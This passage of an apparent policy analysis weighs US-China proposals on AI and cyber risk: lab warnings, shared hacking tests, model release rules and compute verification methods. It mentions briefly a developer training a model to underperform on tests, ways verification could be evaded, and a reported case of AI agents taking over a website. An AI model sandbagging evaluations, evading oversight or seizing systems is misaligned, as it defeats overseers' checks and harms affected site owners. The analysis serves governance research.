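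Each government would have to answer the other's requests promptly and stop protecting hackers who are useful to it. This could weaken China's spying if, as American researchers suspect, some of its contractors spy for the state and also steal for themselves. The Americans would have to hand over evidence that shows what they can see on foreign networks. They would also worry about helping Chinese police pursue dissidents, since China treats some political speech online as a crime.

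Some of the results would be easy to check. If the FBI asks Chinese police to disconnect a server in Guangzhou, it can see within hours whether the server still responds. The two governments could also publish how many requests each received and how long it took to reply. It would be much harder to tell whether police who couldn't find a suspect had really looked for him.

The two countries have no extradition treaty, so each would have to prosecute its own residents. Many gangs operate from third countries, where neither police force has authority. Political disputes are probably the greater danger. The ministerial talks on cybercrime that began in 2015 lapsed within a few years, and Beijing has often cut off contact during disputes with Washington.

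### Warnings between laboratories

American officials floated this idea before the September summit. Kyle Chan of Brookings supports a similar but more modest step, sharing limited information about AI misuse and safety incidents, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

Companies would bear most of the burden. A useful warning has to describe an attacker's behaviour precisely enough for another company to recognise it, for example by listing the order in which the attacker tries different ways into a network. This detail also reveals something about how the sender monitors its customers. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and American authorities can compel companies to hand over data, so a laboratory that receives a warning can't promise that it will stay with its security team.

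Breaches would be hard to spot. If Anthropic hears nothing from DeepSeek for six months, DeepSeek may have seen no attackers, failed to look for them or decided not to report them. The companies could run drills in which one carries out a harmless mock attack through the other's service and waits for a warning. Both companies, and probably both governments, would have to agree to the drills.

Attackers could avoid the arrangement by downloading an open-weight model, and the dispute over distillation gives American companies another reason not to take part. An agreement on accidents may be a better place to start than one on crime. In the spring of 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. If such agents turned up on a Chinese company's servers, the company would want to know whom to contact,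 and OpenAI would want to be told.

### Comparing tests of hacking ability

Singer wants the two governments to start with how they test models for extreme risks, which he compares to crash-testing cars. They could discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before release. He thinks this has become more realistic since 2024. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with a short list of dangers, including offensive hacking.

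*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars. The researchers read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by risk or type of rule, and rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject. They found strong agreement on the need for reliable and transparent systems, and moderate agreement on testing and on dangerous capabilities, including hacking. For example, Biden's 2023 order on AI warned about autonomous cyber capabilities and a Chinese standard warned that AI might write malicious software, but Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content. Both countries' documents also stressed protecting model weights from theft. The researchers recommend government talks on testing and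 on keeping advanced AI from private groups.

The study shows what each country told its own public, which may differ from what its negotiators would accept. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and did not measure how consistently different readers sorted the passages. Much of the American evidence comes from Biden's order, which Trump has rescinded, but American interest in the subject seems to have survived. Trump's order and memorandum of June 2026 emphasise cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing.

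Each side would give up little by exchanging testing methods, and could check most of what it received. If Chinese testers explained a method, American testers could try it on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and compare the scores. They couldn't tell whether the Chinese testers had withheld a better method, but they would be no worse off. Outdated tests are a more likely reason for the exchange to fail, since models went from failing AISI's expert-level exercises to passing most of them in about a year.

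### Would shared tests teach attack?

A realistic hacking test contains working examples of things to hack, so sharing one could help the other side attack. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers this risk in a broader comparison of verification methods, shared protocols, common infrastructure and evaluations (tests of what models can do). For each area, it examines whether cooperation would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone an opening to do harm.

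They conclude that verification research and protocols are the less risky areas, though they don't advise against the other two. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. These conclusions are informed judgements based on examples, not measurements. Singer, Siddiqui and Harack are all among the paper's 22 authors, so the agreement between their works is less independent than it looks.

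According to Bucknall and colleagues, evaluations can help attackers in at least two ways. First, testers look for techniques that bring out a model's best performance, and attackers can use the same techniques. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks. Second, a test gives someone who wants to build a better hacking model a way to measure progress.

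Cyber ranges are probably the riskiest thing to share. Developers often improve a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding success. A simulated company network with automatic scoring provides both the task and the reward, so the recipient could use it to train a model to carry out cyberattacks more effectively.

Sharing methods without the contents of the tests can avoid most of this danger. AISI's software for running evaluations, Inspect, is already public, and using it doesn't reveal what is in AISI's private tests. Officials could compare how they check whether a model was trained on the answers, or what score should delay a release. Singer would bar both sides from explaining how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, and from sharing specialised knowledge from fields such as biology.

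This kind of limit has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A description of what a cyber range measures could also be shared without revealing sensitive information, but sharing the range itself would reveal it.

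### Common rules for the most capable models

Teng wants the two governments to align safety standards for advanced models that could affect cyber operations or critical infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint technical standards for protecting model weights. Some Chinese developers may be receptive, since Tsinghua CISS reports that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai have recently spoken about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. A common rule might apply to any model that scores above a set level on hacking tests. The developer would have to protect the weights from theft and delay publishing them until software makers had fixed the flaws the model could find.

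Better security would cost companies money, but neither government wants its best models stolen. The two countries' intelligence services might be less keen, because stronger protection at Moonshot would also keep the NSA out. Rules on release would mainly affect China, because its leading companies publish their weights. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as earlier access to the security fixes that models like Mythos make possible.

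A forbidden release of a model's weights would be easy to notice, because anyone could download them. British and American testers, for example, assessed Kimi K3 in the month it came out. Poor security, by contrast, might come to light only after a theft, if at all. A government could also train a powerful model for its own hackers and never release it.

The threshold would be hard to maintain. Users can improve a released model with extra training or better software around it, so one that scored just below the limit in March might exceed it by June. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead uses the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in for danger. Computing is easier to measure, but it becomes a worse guide as developers learn to get more capable models from less of it. Baker,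 Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that any rule could hold back a given ability indefinitely. They would use rules on the newest models to give defenders time to prepare.

### What inspectors could see

Harack and colleagues think robust agreements against creating cyber weapons are infeasible, because governments can build and store them in secret. Training a frontier model is harder to hide, since it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. A few companies control the supply of those chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

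Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders not to notice it. It measures size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Chips | Power needed | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
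| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study in which a computer program searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records and other public sources also help. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

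Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Satellites could not detect someone using a downloaded model for an attack, or removing its safeguards on a rented machine. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their review to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They think monitoring chips and their connections might also track small-scale use of a closed model, but only if every copy stayed on monitored hardware. Such checks could help Washington find out whether China was training a stronger model, but they would not show whether the Ministry of State Security was using Kimi K3 against an American power company.

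### The main ways to check

Most proposals start with declarations, in which companies report their chips and how they use them. The other methods test whether the declarations are true and complete.

| Method | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Simple for chip ownership; harder for use | Data centre locations; model weights, training data and code |
| Satellites and location checks | Satellites work for large sites; checks by signal delay are new | Little beyond location |
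| Records kept by the chips | Some features exist, but experts expect hackers to defeat them | Chip designs and models |
| Devices that record network traffic or power use | Still need research and trials | Details of what the chips are doing |
| Agreed tests in a secure data centre | Small pilots only | The model and the tests, if security fails |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Could start soon; reliability unknown | Anything the staff know |

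Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel and on-site inspection as established, but only inspection as invasive. The paper suggests using export enforcement to try out methods that later agreements could adopt. China may not see such checks as harmless. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in chips sold to China, after American lawmakers called for location tracking.

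Agreed tests would need the most elaborate arrangements. In the design by Harack and colleagues, the two governments build and guard a neutral data centre together. The developer's own data centre produces cryptographic commitments for the models and data it uses. The developer then loads a model into the neutral centre, and the commitments prove that it is the same one. The other government runs its secret tests there, and only the results leave the building. In principle, neither side learns the other's secrets, but two of the world's best hacking services would have strong reasons to try to break in.

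In a small pilot, Britain's AISI worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to try confidential tests, using hardware that lets two parties combine private data without showing it to each other. Baker and colleagues, who mention the pilot, expect that skilled attackers could hack current versions of this hardware.

The two 2025 reviews differ somewhat on timing. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install devices outside the chips within several months, and governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. New security features inside chips would take longer and raise more suspicion, because nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues describe possible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but expect violators to get around the technical methods until research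 advances substantially. Their caution seems sensible, since nobody has tested these systems against a determined government.

Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready", while Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rely mainly on staff. Their doubt seems justified for secret military work, because an employee in either country who told foreigners about it would risk a long prison sentence.

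Researchers have continued to refine the technical methods for verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI computers at its connection to the outside world, so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that work on verification could also show people how to evade it. The two governments' September statements on their AI dialogue don't mention verification.

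### Ranking the six proposals

In the table below, 1 means easiest to check or most risk removed. The second ranking assumes that both sides keep the agreement.

| Proposal | Ease of checking | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | 1 | 6 |
| Joint action against criminals | 2 | 3 |
| Rules on securing and releasing models | 3 | 2 |
| No attacks on hospitals or nuclear command | 4 | 1 |
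| Warnings between laboratories | 5 | 4 |
| Human decision before disruption | 6 | 5 |

The ban on attacks ranks first for reducing risk because it would cover nuclear command. Even a small reduction in the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch is worth more than a large reduction in ordinary hacking. If the ban covered only hospitals, it would rank fourth or fifth, since criminals probably threaten hospitals more than either government does.

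Rules on models come next because they could delay thousands of groups at once from getting powerful tools, though they can't affect models that people have already downloaded. Their rank for ease of checking is an average, because a rule on release alone would be as easy to check as anything on the list, while a rule on security would be among the hardest.

Joint police work could reduce the attacks that were already rising in the autumn of 2026, but it would miss gangs in countries that don't cooperate. Warnings between AI laboratories would help only against attackers who use a company's own service. They would still be more useful than a rule requiring a human decision, because people already choose the targets in most operations. Such a rule would mainly prevent automatic retaliation, which is dangerous but probably rare.

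Exchanging test methods removes little risk by itself, but a rule about dangerous models needs a test that both governments accept. The two governments could therefore sensibly begin by exchanging test methods and cooperating against criminals. They could probably agree on both because neither step would require them to restrain their own hackers, but for the same reason the largest dangers would remain.
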